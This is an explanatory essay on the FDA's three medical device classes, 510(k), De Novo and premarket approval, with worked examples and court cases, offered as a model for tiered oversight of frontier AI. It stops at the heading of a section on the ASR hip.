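# FDA medical device classes as a template for tiered oversight of frontier AI

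## The three device classes, from registration to full approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three legal classes, and a maker's duties grow with the class. A manual toothbrush is in Class I, an electronic thermometer in Class II and an implantable pacemaker in Class III. Generally, the toothbrush company has to register with the FDA and list its products, while the pacemaker company has to produce clinical evidence and wait for approval. People who think about AI oversight look to this scheme because it focuses scrutiny where it is most needed. An AI regulator would face a similar problem, because most AI systems are harmless, a few might be very dangerous, and people qualified to tell the difference are scarce.

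In US law, a medical device is roughly a product for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or function, that, unlike a drug, does not work mainly through chemical action. Tongue depressors, MRI scanners and some software all qualify. Whether a product qualifies depends on its *intended use*, the purpose its maker claims for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A step-counting app can therefore stay outside the FDA's reach, but probably not if its maker claims it detects heart disease.

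A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The comparison with medical devices is awkward because the developer of such a model claims no single purpose for it. Lawmakers have often relied instead on a *compute threshold*, which is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations. A compute threshold measures what went into making a model and gives no direct information about how people will use it.

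### What the 1976 law tests

Until 1976 the FDA had little say over devices before they went on sale, apart from some products it handled as drugs. In 1970 a government study group, the Cooper Committee, recommended sorting devices by comparative risk. Injuries from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, then added to the pressure on Congress, and President Gerald Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on May 28, 1976. The law still treats devices marketed before that date differently from later ones.

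Congress did not quite adopt a ranking by risk. The test, in the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, turns on which controls would give "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. General controls are basic duties on devices of every class, such as registration, honest labelling and reporting of harm. Special controls are extra requirements for one type of Class II device, for instance a performance standard or a patient registry. Premarket approval (PMA) means that the maker has to prove the case for the device itself before selling it. The classes then work like this:

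- Class I takes devices for which general controls are enough. It also takes devices about which the FDA has too little information to say, so long as they don't support life, aren't of substantial importance in preventing ill health and pose no potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.
- Class II takes devices for which general controls fall short, but about which the FDA has enough information to write special controls that close the gap.
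- Class III takes devices that meet two conditions at once. The information is too thin to show that general or special controls would do, and the stakes are high: the device supports life, or is of substantial importance in preventing ill health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

"Reasonable assurance" allows for some risk. The FDA must weigh a device's probable benefit against its probable risk for the people it is intended for, under the conditions of use on the label. A pacemaker that occasionally fails can pass, because the patients who need one would do worse without it.

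The statute classifies devices by how much depends on them and how well they are understood. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, a web page for manufacturers, labels the classes by risk: low to moderate for Class I, moderate to high for Class II, and high for Class III. These labels overlap because risk is only part of the test. Class III is for devices that combine high stakes with missing knowledge. A device that could kill someone can be in Class II if doctors and engineers understand how it fails and the FDA can write rules against the failure, and even a device that nobody has studied can be in Class I if little depends on it.

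An AI tier built on the same logic would depend on how much harm a model could do and on whether anyone knows which safeguards work. People who borrow the idea tend to leave out the second criterion. Knowledge of which safeguards work for frontier models is still poor, so the device logic supports placing them in the top tier, at least for now.

The FDA classifies types of device, not individual products. There are about 1,700 generic types in 16 medical specialties, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, so a new toothbrush company only has to look up "manual toothbrush" to find its product's class. Congress told the FDA to consult panels of outside experts on how to classify the types already on sale in 1976. The panels consist of clinicians, engineers and scientists, plus a consumer representative and an industry representative who do not vote. For implants and life-supporting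 devices, the panel had to recommend Class III unless it found that this was unnecessary, in which case it had to give its reasons.

A device of a type that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 starts in Class III automatically, even if the FDA has not found it dangerous. There are a few ways out, two of which the FDA restated in a June 2026 notice. The agency can find the device substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a similar device already lawfully on sale that does not itself need premarket approval, or it can grant a De Novo request, the route for a new device of low or moderate risk with no predicate. It can also reclassify the type. Most new devices that go through review are found substantially equivalent, so the default keeps fewer products in Class III than it seems to. Still, it puts the burden of argument on whoever brings something unprecedented, which is probably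 the statute's most attractive feature for people worried about AI.

Not every Class III device has needed full approval to be sold. The FDA put some device types from before 1976 in Class III but let their makers keep selling them, and let competitors bring out equivalents through 510(k) clearance, until it issued an order calling for PMA applications.

### The attempt to say what belongs in Class III

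Much depends on the vague phrase "insufficient information," which the FDA tried to tighten in a 2014 proposed rule, *Medical Device Classification Procedures*. The agency complained that people read the statute in opposite ways. Some thought the FDA could require Class III measures, such as clinical trials that independently establish safety and effectiveness, as special controls in Class II. Others thought every high-risk device belonged in Class III, however well people understood the risks. The FDA rejected the second reading. It wrote that comparison with a predicate suits the overwhelming majority of devices that need premarket review, including many that support life.

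The proposal would have named five categories of potentially high-risk device for Class III. One covered devices with known risks that the benefits justify but that general and special controls can't contain. Another covered devices whose balance of risk and benefit is unknown or unfavourable. The FDA argued that if nobody knows what can go wrong, a reviewer can't know which measurements to compare with the predicate's, and learns little from the comparison. A third covered devices whose safety depends so heavily on how they are made that the FDA needs to see full manufacturing information before sale.

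The FDA dropped the new class definitions from its final rule, *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2018), but kept the procedural parts. It had received 15 sets of comments, mostly from manufacturers and their associations. Many commenters feared that the new definitions would push more devices into Class III. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that two industry groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, raised this concern. Other commenters feared that narrower wording would let high-risk devices into lower classes, and commenters on both sides questioned the agency's authority to make the change. The FDA appears not to have tried again, so the 1976 wording, with later amendments, still defines the classes.

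That leaves the question to case-by-case decisions. In August 2026 the FDA proposed moving digital breast tomosynthesis systems, which build a layered X-ray image of the breast, from Class III to Class II, according to RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory professionals. Since 2012 the agency has been able to reclassify a device type by administrative order instead of a full rulemaking. For a type in use before 1976, it publishes a proposed order with the evidence, holds a panel meeting, considers comments and then issues the final order. For a newer type, the panel meeting is optional. Either way, a type can move to a lower class because people have learned how to control its risks, even if the physical hazard hasn't changed.

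### Class I: registration and the basic duties

Take the toothbrush. The company that makes it first registers its establishment with the FDA and renews the registration every year. The duty reaches well beyond factories, to contract sterilizers, repackagers, US importers and firms that write a device's specifications and leave the manufacture to others. The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) has 28,317 active registrations on June 30, 2026, and 15,331 of them are foreign. (MDUFA is the Medical Device User Fee Amendments, the series of laws under which companies pay fees and the FDA commits itself to review times.)

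The registration fee is $13,785 for the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026, up from $11,423 the year before, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The fee is the same for toothbrushes as for pacemakers, though some small businesses in hardship can get a waiver.

By the end of June 2026 the FDA had collected about $323 million in registration fees for the fiscal year. Over the same nine months it received 63 PMA applications and major supplements, which would have brought in less than $37 million even if every applicant had paid the full application fee. The many lightly regulated firms evidently fund a good part of the scheme. An AI regulator that registered only a handful of frontier developers would have no such base of fee-payers. The balance for devices may shift a little, since the FDA expects the next fee agreement to lower registration and submission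 fees for domestic firms.

After registering, a company must list with the FDA the devices it handles at the site. Each device's labelling must be truthful and give adequate directions for use; otherwise the device is "misbranded" and the company may not lawfully sell it. Quality system rules govern how a company designs, makes and checks its products and handles complaints, and they cover every device unless a regulation grants an exemption. Exemptions are common in Class I, and the FDA writes them for each type of device. The regulation for manual toothbrushes, for instance, lists the general controls that manufacturers may skip and the limits on those exemptions. A company that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must report it, even if the device is in Class I.

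Most Class I device types and some Class II types can be sold without prior FDA review. They are exempt from the 510(k) notification, which the FDA would otherwise use to compare the product with a predicate, according to the FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*. An exempt company must still meet every other requirement unless the regulation expressly waives it. The exemption is also limited to familiar products, meaning those with features already found, or reasonably foreseeable, in marketed devices of the same type. If the toothbrush company gave its brush a new medical purpose or a fundamentally different technology, it would have to file a notification.

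The list of exempt device types keeps growing. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires the FDA to look periodically for types that no longer need a 510(k). In 2017 the agency identified 66 Class I product codes (its labels for specific kinds of device) and more than 330 Class II codes. The most recent notice, in October 2026, added 14 codes for clinical toxicology tests.

Registration gives the FDA a record of who makes each device and where, so inspectors know where to go when something fails. The toothbrush maker submits no test results, and the agency does not decide whether the toothbrush is safe when it accepts the form. FDA rules treat it as misbranding for a company to suggest that a registration number amounts to official approval. A register of frontier models would be useful in the same way, but it would provide no evidence about whether any particular model is safe.

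The thermometer is one step up, in Class II. A wrong reading can lead to a wrong decision about a sick child, so good labelling and a registered factory aren't really enough. Special controls make sense for a device like this because the ways it goes wrong are familiar and a technician can measure the error with a water bath. For Class II devices, the FDA can require performance standards, particular test data before sale, special labelling, patient registries or surveillance after sale. Most Class II devices also go through 510(k) clearance, but in June 2025 the FDA exempted one product code of clinical electronic thermometers from it. So the class determines which kinds of control apply, while whether the FDA reviews a product before sale is a partly separate decision.

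### Class III: premarket approval step by step

Suppose a company has designed a new pacemaker. Pacemakers are a standard example of a Class III device in guides such as the one from Registrar Corp, a compliance consultancy. Bench and animal tests look good, but the company has no patient data. It can't sell the pacemaker or simply ship it to hospitals for a trial.

To use an unapproved device in clinical research, the company applies for an investigational device exemption. If the device poses a significant risk, as a pacemaker does, both the FDA and an institutional review board (the committee that protects research subjects) must agree to the study. The FDA has 30 days to object. Before paying for the trial, the company can also ask in writing for a meeting about what evidence the eventual application will need. The FDA must specify the type of evidence in writing within 30 days after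 that meeting, and its answer binds the agency unless following it could harm public health.

The pivotal trial is the main study supporting the application, and it often follows a smaller feasibility study. The U.S. Code calls for "well-controlled investigations", including one or more clinical investigations "where appropriate", from which qualified experts can fairly conclude that the device does what its maker claims. The FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence if it is sufficient, and it must consider the least burdensome way of showing effectiveness. No rule requires a randomized trial for every Class III device. Premarket approval leaves much to the FDA's discretion, which people who cite it as a gold standard for AI sometimes overlook.

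A PMA application runs to many volumes. According to Clarivate, a data company that serves the industry, it includes a description of the device and its intended use, results of clinical and non-clinical studies, case reports, a description of manufacturing and the proposed labelling. FDA staff first check that the application is complete enough to accept, then that it is fit for substantive review. Of the 74 applications and major supplements received in fiscal 2023, staff refused to accept nine at the first check. The agency then aims to give the company a substantive response within 90 days.

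While reviewers read the application, FDA inspectors may visit the factory to see whether the company can make the device as described, and may check hospitals' trial records against the data submitted. The agency can refuse approval if the manufacturing falls short. For 510(k) clearance, by contrast, the statute generally bars the FDA from withholding its decision over a factory's failure to meet manufacturing rules, unless the failure is likely to create a serious risk to health.

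The FDA can put an application before an advisory panel of outside experts, in a meeting where the company also presents. The panel's advice does not bind the agency, but the agency has to give reasons if it decides otherwise. Panels have become rare, although popular accounts treat them as the centrepiece of the process. By the FDA's count, four of the 73 applications it filed for review from fiscal 2023 were on the panel track, three of 67 from fiscal 2024, and none of 86 from fiscal 2025.

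The FDA decides whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, and gives no credit for resembling another device. A "not approvable" letter explains what is wrong with the application, which the company can then amend, so the letter is often not final. Among applications that did not go to an advisory panel, the FDA sent such letters on 14 of the 69 it decided from fiscal 2023, 8 of 63 from 2024 and 6 of 73 from 2025. Applications may have improved, or reviewers may have become more lenient. But the numbers are small, and 13 of the 2025 applications were still awaiting a decision at the end of June 2026, so the trend is weak evidence for either explanation.

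**Conditions and later changes.** Approval usually comes with conditions, such as periodic reports (for which the company pays $22,286 a year) and sometimes a further study of patients after the device goes on sale. Later changes that affect safety or effectiveness generally need a PMA supplement. A new use or a major redesign with substantial new clinical data needs a panel-track supplement, which seldom goes to a panel despite its name. Other significant changes to design or labelling need a 180-day supplement. Minor ones need a real-time supplement, which the company and reviewers settle in a meeting or call. Many changes in manufacturing method need only a 30-day notice, for which the fee is $10,188.

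| Filing | Standard fee from October 2026 | FDA's time goal | Received in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PMA application | $636,732 | 180 FDA days, or 320 with a panel | 88, including panel-track supplements |
| Panel-track supplement | $509,386 | 180 FDA days, or 320 with a panel | Within the 88 above |
| 180-day supplement | $95,510 | 180 FDA days | 208 |
| Real-time supplement | $44,571 | 90 FDA days | 274 |

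The standard fee for a 510(k) notification is $28,653. A qualifying small business pays $159,183 for a PMA application, and the FDA can waive the fee for its first PMA application. These fees are small compared with the cost of a pivotal trial.

The FDA's time goals are measured in "FDA days," which count only the time the file is with the agency and not the time the company spends answering questions. The FDA almost always meets these goals, as it did for 68 of the 69 fiscal 2023 applications reviewed without a panel. Those 69 applications still took an average of 298 days from submission to decision, 169 with the FDA and 129 with the company, and about a fifth took 454 days or longer. The fiscal 2025 average is 240 days so far, but it will probably rise as the slower cases are decided. None of these figures include the trial, which is finished before the company applies. For proposals to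 apply "FDA-style approval" to frontier models, whose developers now release new versions every few months, the total times are more relevant than the FDA-day goals.

In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 482 supplements of the 180-day and real-time types, more than five times the 88 original applications and panel-track supplements. Most filings in the highest device class concern changes to devices that already have approval. The Congressional Research Service notes that the whole system relies on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same. Pacemakers mostly fit that expectation. For products that change constantly, Congress has since allowed makers to get some changes authorized in advance, but supplements remain the usual route.

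### After sale

The duties after sale are mostly general controls, so in principle they apply to toothbrushes as well as pacemakers. Manufacturers have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that could do so if it happened again. They have five working days when they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals also have reporting duties. These reports depend on someone noticing that a device may be involved. If a pacemaker patient dies at home, the death may look like the result of heart disease, and no one will report it unless somebody checks the device.

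When a product turns out to be faulty, the company usually starts the recall itself, though the FDA can order one if the device would probably cause serious harm or death. Some recalls leave the product in use. For an implant, a recall can mean a software update or a letter telling doctors what to watch for, since surgery to remove a working pacemaker carries its own risks. The FDA grades recalls by seriousness, and a Class I recall is the most serious kind, even though Class I devices are the least risky. The agency can also require a company to notify users, or to repair, replace or refund a device, and in extreme cases it can ban a device.

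Most devices now carry a unique device identifier, which helps locate them in a recall. This code identifies the model and often includes the batch or serial number. The FDA also orders makers of certain implants, such as pacemakers, to track each device to the individual patient. It can also order a company to run a surveillance study of a Class II or Class III device already on sale, for example if failure would be likely to have serious health consequences or if the device stays in the body for more than a year.

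Besides helping the FDA correct mistakes after a device is sold, these powers can affect how much evidence it requires beforehand. When the FDA reviews a PMA application, the U.S. Code requires it to consider whether controls after sale could reduce the evidence of effectiveness it would otherwise need before approval. Congress reasonably wanted useful devices to reach patients sooner. But weak reporting can then do more harm than delaying a recall, because the agency may have already accepted thinner evidence in reliance on that reporting.

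## How 510(k) clearance works

Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, estimated that about 98% of the devices needing FDA review before sale reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The other 2% go through premarket approval (PMA) or a variant of it for small groups of patients. The name 510(k) comes from the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires a company to notify the FDA at least 90 days before it puts a device on sale. The company must then wait for an order finding its device "substantially equivalent" to a predicate. A PMA reviewer has to decide whether a device is safe and effective, while a 510(k) reviewer has to decide whether it is as safe and effective as something already on the market, which is usually much easier.

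### Why Congress allowed comparison

In 1976 hospitals used many devices that the FDA had never reviewed. Congress left them on sale because withdrawing them all while their makers ran trials was impractical. But new devices started in Class III, which would have given incumbents an unfair advantage. A company that had sold thermometers since 1970 could have kept selling them, while a rival with a nearly identical thermometer would have needed full premarket approval. Substantial equivalence removed this advantage. If the rival's thermometer matches the old one, it goes into the same class and its maker takes on the same duties.

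The FDA's main guidance on 510(k) clearance, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), allows a predicate to be a device from before 1976, a device that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or a device that it has previously found substantially equivalent. Each clearance therefore adds a possible predicate for the next company. Comparison with predicates might have faded away if only devices from before 1976 qualified. Makers often choose a recently cleared device, which may itself have been compared with another cleared device, and so on back to a device that the FDA did not review before it went on sale.

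### The test, question by question

To pass the test in the U.S. Code, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, the company's information must also show that the device is as safe and effective as a lawfully marketed one, and the differences must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness." FDA staff turned their version of the test into a flowchart in a 1986 memorandum, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, and the agency redrew it in 2014 to follow the statute more closely.

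| Reviewer's question | Favourable answer | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Is the predicate lawfully marketed? | Yes: continue | Not equivalent; PMA or De Novo |
| Is the intended use the same? | Yes: continue | Not equivalent; PMA or De Novo |
| Is the technology the same? | Yes: cleared | Go to the next question |
| Do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? | No: continue | Not equivalent; PMA or De Novo |
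| Are the proposed test methods acceptable? | Yes: continue | Not equivalent on this evidence; the company can file again |
| Do the data show substantial equivalence? | Yes: cleared | Not equivalent on this evidence; the company can file again |

A device can easily qualify as a predicate. The statute excludes devices that the FDA itself took off the market or that a court found to be misbranded or adulterated. A product that a company withdraws after patients get hurt can still serve as a predicate. Since companies start most recalls themselves, the statute probably excludes few of the devices that a cautious reviewer would reject.

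The company chooses the predicate and may cite several with the same intended use. A new dialysis catheter can take its tip from one earlier catheter and its external section from another. The company may not take the intended use from one device and the technology from another device with a different use. The FDA calls this a "split predicate." Without that ban, a company could get clearance to use a familiar technology for a familiar purpose even if no one had ever tried the two together on a patient.

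The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use, meaning its general purpose, from its indications, meaning the particular disease and patients it is for. A new indication can fall within an existing intended use. For example, a metal plate for breaks at the end of a long bone has the same intended use as one for breaks in the middle, because both hold a fracture in place.

The guidance also describes a surgical device that the FDA had cleared for ablating (destroying) heart tissue. When the maker proposed it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the FDA called this a new intended use and required premarket approval. Surgeons would have to create long, complex lines of scar tissue, with more risk of damage, and the procedure would benefit patients only if their heart rhythm improved. The FDA's review of the predicate had not covered these issues. Reviewers closely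 examine changes in use from diagnosis to screening, from adults to children and from hospital to home.

FDA reviewers judge a device's intended use from its proposed labelling. If they think doctors are reasonably likely to use the device for something else that could cause harm, the agency can clear it with limitations. Only about 10% of findings of non-equivalence are based on a new intended use.

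New devices are rarely identical to their predicates, so clearance often depends on whether the new technology raises a "different question." The FDA defines this as a question that the new technology raises, that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern. A laser for dissecting embryos fails this test when the predicate is a mechanical tool, because the laser's heat might harm the embryo and reviewers did not have to consider heat for the mechanical tool. A knee implant with a new coating passes because reviewers still need to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed, as they did with the old coating, even if the answers differ.

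A reviewer can make almost any two devices look alike or different by wording the question more or less generally. For example, "Does it damage the embryo?" applies equally to the laser and the mechanical tool. The worked examples in the guidance limit this freedom but don't remove it. The FDA acknowledges that it rarely stops a device at this step.

If the differences between a device and its predicate don't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, the company still has to show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Reviewers first consider whether a description of the device is enough, which it very rarely is. They then turn to bench tests of properties such as strength, sterility and software performance, then to animal or biocompatibility studies, and finally to studies in patients. The FDA wrote in 2014 that its Office of Device Evaluation requested clinical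 data for less than 10% of 510(k)s. That figure is old, but it gives a sense of how 510(k) review differs from premarket approval, which is usually based on clinical studies. Reviewers are most likely to ask for patient data when a bench test can't reproduce how people will use the device, or when the technology has changed significantly without raising different questions of safety or effectiveness.

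A device can count as "as safe and effective" as its predicate while carrying somewhat more risk, if it also brings more benefit. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018) covers these trade-offs.

The consequences of a failed 510(k) depend on why it failed. If the data fall short, the FDA usually asks for more, and even after a formal rejection the company can run better tests and file a new 510(k). More data can't fix the problem if the device has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. Such a device is in Class III by law, and the company needs premarket approval unless the device qualifies for De Novo.

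The process is fairly quick by the standards of device regulation. The FDA agreed to cut the total time to decision from 128 calendar days in 2023 to 112 in 2027, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* reported in August 2026 that under the next fee agreement, the agency would focus on making reviews more consistent instead of speeding them up further.

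### De Novo: when there is nothing to compare

A low-risk device can fail the 510(k) test because it is new. Before 1997, its maker had to seek premarket approval or petition the FDA to reclassify it. Congress created the De Novo route that year, but a company could use it only after the FDA had rejected its 510(k). Since 2012, companies have been able to apply directly.

In De Novo review, the FDA judges a device on its own rather than against a predicate. The company has to show that general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type in Class I or II and, for Class II, writes the special controls. The device can then serve as a predicate, so once the first company has made the case for the whole type, its competitors can seek clearance by comparing their devices with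 that one.

On November 30, 2026, the FDA published orders classifying two types of software (The Priority Review, *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026*, 2026). One type analyses images from a camera that the patient swallows, and its special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The other predicts how tissue will respond after ablation. Both classifications date from December 2023, so the agency took almost three years to add them to the published regulations.

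De Novo seems to get less attention than 510(k) from people who want to copy the device system for AI. It may deserve more, because the FDA has to work out which safeguards suit a new kind of product before it clears competing products by comparing them with the first one.

### A chain of four devices

Suppose that in 1974 a company began selling an alarm for hospital wards, an air-filled pad under the mattress that sounds when a patient stops breathing. The FDA later put this type of device in Class II. Three more companies then bring out products (all four are invented):

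- **The belt (1985).** A chest strap with an electrical sensor does the same job. Its maker cites the pad, which was lawfully on sale before 1976. The intended use is the same: to warn nurses that an adult patient has stopped breathing. The technology differs, but reviewers decide that the questions are still whether the alarm catches pauses and how often it sounds for no reason. The belt matches the pad in tests on a mechanical lung, and the FDA clears it.
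- **The patch (1999).** An adhesive sensor counts breaths with software and sends a radio signal to the nurses' station. Its maker cites the belt. A radio signal can drop out, which could not happen with the belt. Reviewers might call this a different question. They decide instead that it is a new version of an old one, whether the alarm reaches a nurse, and they ask for tests of the software and of radio interference. The FDA clears the patch.
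- **The camera (2016).** A ceiling camera films the patient, and software infers breathing from movements of the chest. Its maker cites the patch. Blankets and darkness could defeat it, and a mechanical lung can't reproduce a restless patient, so reviewers ask for a small clinical study against the patch. The results are close enough, and the FDA clears the camera.

No one has compared the camera with the pad. If the camera's maker had cited the pad directly, a reviewer might well have stopped the camera for raising different questions. No one has had to show that breathing alarms save lives either, because the pad was on sale before the law required any evidence, and each later company only had to match the product before it.

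Performance can also drift. Suppose the pad catches 95 of every 100 pauses. A study of limited size can't prove that two devices perform identically, so suppose reviewers accept a true performance up to three points below the predicate's. The belt may then catch 92, the patch 89 and the camera 86. Missed pauses have risen from 5 in 100 to 14, though each new device passed review. This is the worst case, since companies competing for hospital contracts have reasons to improve their products, but a series of comparisons doesn't guarantee improvement. Comparing each new version of an AI model with the last would have the same weakness. A special control could stop the drift by requiring every breathing alarm to catch at least 93 of 100 pauses, whatever its predicate did, a standard the belt would have failed in 1985.

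If the belt's maker withdraws it in 2003 because the strap can tighten and restrict breathing, the patch keeps its clearance. Another company could still cite the belt as a predicate because the withdrawal was voluntary. If the camera's maker decides to sell to parents for use over a baby's cot, the FDA would probably find a new intended use, because the patients would be infants, the setting would be a home and no nurse would be there to respond. The maker would then need a De Novo request or premarket approval instead of a 510(k).

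### When a change needs a new 510(k)

FDA regulations also require the camera's maker to submit a new 510(k) for a major change in the product's intended use, or for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, such as one in design, material, energy source or manufacturing process. A new algorithm for recognizing breaths would almost certainly require a new 510(k), though a new ceiling bracket probably wouldn't.

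The company itself decides whether a change to a cleared device requires a new 510(k). If it decides that it doesn't need to file, it keeps a written record of its reasons, which an FDA inspector may later read and disagree with. The FDA expects the company to compare the changed product with the last version the agency cleared. If the company compared it only with the previous month's version, it could make a long series of small changes, none significant alone, and end up with a quite different device. A company that does need to file can sometimes use a shorter format called a Special 510(k).

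PMA holders have less discretion because they must submit most significant changes to the FDA as supplements. When a cleared product changes often, the company's own engineers and lawyers may make more of the safety decisions than FDA reviewers do.

### What Congress changed, and the Class III devices left behind

Congress has amended the scheme several times. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 put the definition of substantial equivalence, previously a matter of FDA practice, into the statute. Class II had depended on formal performance standards, which the FDA had seldom managed to write. The act introduced special controls, which let reviewers also rely on other measures.

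The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 created the De Novo pathway. It also required reviewers to consider the "least burdensome" way for a company to show equivalence when its device's technology differs from the predicate's, and to request only necessary information. In 2012 Congress defined "necessary" as the minimum that would support a finding of equivalence, but specified that the standard for equivalence had not changed.

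The 1990 act also covered Class III device types from before 1976 that companies could still bring to market through 510(k) clearance. Congress told the FDA to either move these types to a lower class or set a schedule for requiring premarket approval.

Almost two decades later, the FDA had not finished the job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in January 2009 that the FDA had cleared 228 of the 342 submissions it reviewed for Class III devices in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. The cleared submissions covered 24 types of device. By October 2008 the agency had moved four of those types to Class II, and companies could still use 510(k) for the other 20. One of the 20 was metal-on-metal hip implants, some of which later failed in large numbers. In 2012 Congress let the FDA call for PMA applications by administrative order instead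 of a full regulation, which made it easier to work through the backlog.

Clearance by comparison with an older device is hardest to defend in Class III. A new Class II device can rely partly on the FDA's judgement that known controls work for its type. The FDA has made no such judgement for Class III devices, so matching an older one shows only that the new device is about as safe as a product whose safety is an open question.

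### Does clearance show that a device is safe?

The US Supreme Court considered 510(k) clearance in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr had a Medtronic pacemaker whose lead, the wire to the heart, failed in 1990. She needed emergency surgery and sued under Florida law. Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device blocked the suit. But the lead was one of the Class III devices still cleared through 510(k). The FDA had cleared it in 1982 by comparing it with leads from before 1976, and had told the company not to take this as an endorsement of its safety.

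The Court let the suit go ahead. It agreed with a lower court that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety," and noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a PMA review. The justices split over some of Lohr's claims, but all nine agreed that clearance did not block the design defect claim.

In a 2011 report, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that the FDA had asked for advice, concluded that 510(k) can't be a reliable check on safety and effectiveness before sale while the legal standard is equivalence, because no one had systematically assessed the original predicates. It advised the FDA to stop adjusting the process and design a replacement that combined review before sale with monitoring afterwards. The committee said clearance gave little basis for judging whether the devices then on the market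 were safe, but it did not claim that they were unsafe.

The FDA declined to give up the route, and industry groups defended it. The FDA's 2014 guidance says that safety and effectiveness underlie every equivalence decision. The agency says reviewers rely partly on an earlier judgement that the predicate is reasonably safe and effective, and demand more evidence the more the new device differs from it. Special controls can add requirements that don't depend on the predicate. Shapiro also calls substantial equivalence "the right approach for most medical devices." Defenders can also point out that the clearance in *Lohr* predates special controls, so the Court was describing an older and looser process.

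This reply is stronger for some devices than for others. If the special controls for a type include a fixed level of performance, as in the 93-in-100 rule for breathing alarms, clearance is evidence about the device itself. If they only require the company to test its software and write a clear label, clearance shows little more than that the device resembles its predicate. The Institute of Medicine was right that the law guarantees only the resemblance. It doesn't follow that most cleared devices are dangerous, and for familiar products such as thermometers the resemblance is probably enough.

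*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) shows how much the distinction between 510(k) clearance and premarket approval matters in law. Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst during surgery to open a blocked artery. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, and the Supreme Court held 8–1 that federal law blocked the Riegels' claims about its design and labelling under New York law. The agency had reviewed the device itself and required the maker to sell it essentially as approved, so a state jury could not impose different or additional safety requirements. Patients can still sue if a company breaks the federal rules and state law provides a remedy for the same breach.

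Under the two cases, companies that go through full approval get considerable protection from injury suits in exchange, while those that take the cheaper 510(k) route stay exposed to them. Lawsuits therefore provide some of the oversight that federal reviewers don't. Anyone copying the device tiers for another technology would have to decide whether to copy this difference in liability too, because a lighter tier looks much riskier if injured people can't sue.

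### Reform of predicate choice

For several years the FDA has tried to improve predicate chains without changing the law. In 2018 it considered drawing public attention to devices cleared against predicates more than ten years old. Commenters objected to using age as the test, and according to the consultancy RegDesk, the agency came to agree that age was a poor guide. An old implant may have a longer safety record than a new one, but old software may be obsolete.

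In September 2023 the FDA issued a draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, that addressed the predicate's qualities instead. Lockwood's *FDA new guidance for predicate devices* summarizes the advice. A company should list the lawfully marketed devices with the same or similar intended use, then prefer one that the FDA cleared using well-established test methods and that has performed at least as well as expected. It should avoid a predicate with certain safety problems in its use or design, or with a design-related recall. The invented belt, with its tightening strap, would be a bad choice under this advice. The FDA also wanted companies to say more about their predicates in the public summary of each 510(k).

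The FDA's device centre, CDRH, released two other draft guidances at the same time, as agency staff explained in the webinar *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023). One clarifies when a 510(k) needs clinical data, and the other covers evidence for implants.

More than three years later, the predicate guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed all three documents as "Under Construction," separate from the guidance the agency planned to publish that year. Documents on that list can still move forward, as guidance on surgical robots did when the FDA published a draft in September 2026. But *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that those two topics lead the fiscal 2027 priorities, announced on October 1, 2026. The agency did finalize one 510(k) guidance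 that autumn, but it concerns what happens to a clearance when one company sells a product to another, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on transferring 510(k) ownership*.

Even a final version of the FDA guidance wouldn't bind companies, and the statute would still let them cite any lawfully marketed predicate, including one that its maker had recalled for a design fault. Congress would have to amend the law to rule such predicates out.

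## Implants cleared by comparison that later failed

On August 5, 2005, the FDA cleared the ASR, an artificial hip from DePuy Orthopaedics, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Five years later, DePuy recalled it worldwide after selling about 93,000. In some patients, metal debris from the joint had destroyed the surrounding soft tissue. The ASR and a type of mesh for pelvic surgery are probably the best-known failures among devices cleared through 510(k), and critics use both to argue that comparison with a predicate is the wrong test.

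The comparison standard itself may be flawed. It is also possible that the FDA accepted weak evidence under a reasonable standard, or that companies and regulators reacted too slowly once patients were getting hurt. Congress would have to change the standard, but the FDA could ask for better bench tests or track patients more closely under existing law.

### The ASR hip

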